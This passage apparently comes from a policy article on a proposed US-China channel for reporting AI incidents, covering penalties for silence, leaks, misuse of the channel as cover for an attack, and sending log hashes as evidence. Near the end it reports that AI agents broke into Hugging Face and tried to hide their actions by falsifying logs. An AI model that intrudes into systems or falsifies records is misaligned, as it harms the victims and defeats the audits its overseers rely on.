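Deliberate silence is harder to deal with, because a government that wants to hide an incident can tell its duty officer not to send the form, even if he has standing permission. Yuyuan Tantian wanted consequences for failing to report. Any serious penalty, such as a trade sanction, would require proof that the other government had known of the incident, and the negotiators would spend years on what counted as proof. A more realistic consequence is that if a question goes unanswered for 72 hours, the government that asked it may say so publicly. Each side could also count the notices it has sent and received, and the two could review the totals at an annual meeting. A count of zero would prove little, because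 it could mean that nothing happened, that nobody was looking, or that somebody kept quiet.

If Washington had to send most of the early notices, critics in Congress would call the arrangement one-sided. Washington's best answer is that a warning also protects the United States, because it makes China less likely to mistake the accident for an attack.

Triolo thinks that the channel could remain useful when tensions are high but that its durability depends on how well the two governments protect sensitive information. Neither can promise much protection, since the receiving side's intelligence agencies will read every notice. In Washington, members of Congress will also ask to see the notices, and a leak could move a company's share price within minutes. The draft's main protection is that the form contains little information. A leaked notice would embarrass a company, but it would not tell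 anyone how to build the company's model or break into the system the model had attacked. For the same reason, a sender should not describe an unrepaired software flaw, even though the other side's defenders might want to know about it.

The worst failure would be a government using the channel as cover for an attack. It could attack a port's computers with AI agents, report that a private company had lost control of them, and hope the other side would wait for more information while the damage spread. The draft leaves the receiving government free to block the agents, shut down its own systems or raise its alert level at any time. The clause on acknowledgements makes clear that acknowledging a report does not mean accepting its account. If the sender says the activity has stopped but it continues from the listed addresses, the receiving government will soon know that the claim was false.

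An honest sender has the opposite problem, because the other side may not believe that the incident was an accident. Records made at the time would help, but few companies would hand their logs to a foreign government on the first day. They could instead send a hash of each log file, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file that reveals nothing useful about its contents. Changing even one letter in the file produces a different string, so if the company later shares a log, the other side can recalculate the hash and check whether the file has changed since the first notice.

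A hash cannot show that the log was accurate to begin with. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A government planning an attack could also prepare false logs. The method therefore offers some reassurance about a minor intrusion but very little about a serious one. Sisson says both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involves nuclear command systems. The duty officers could pass the notice up within minutes, but the presidents would have to decide whether to believe it.
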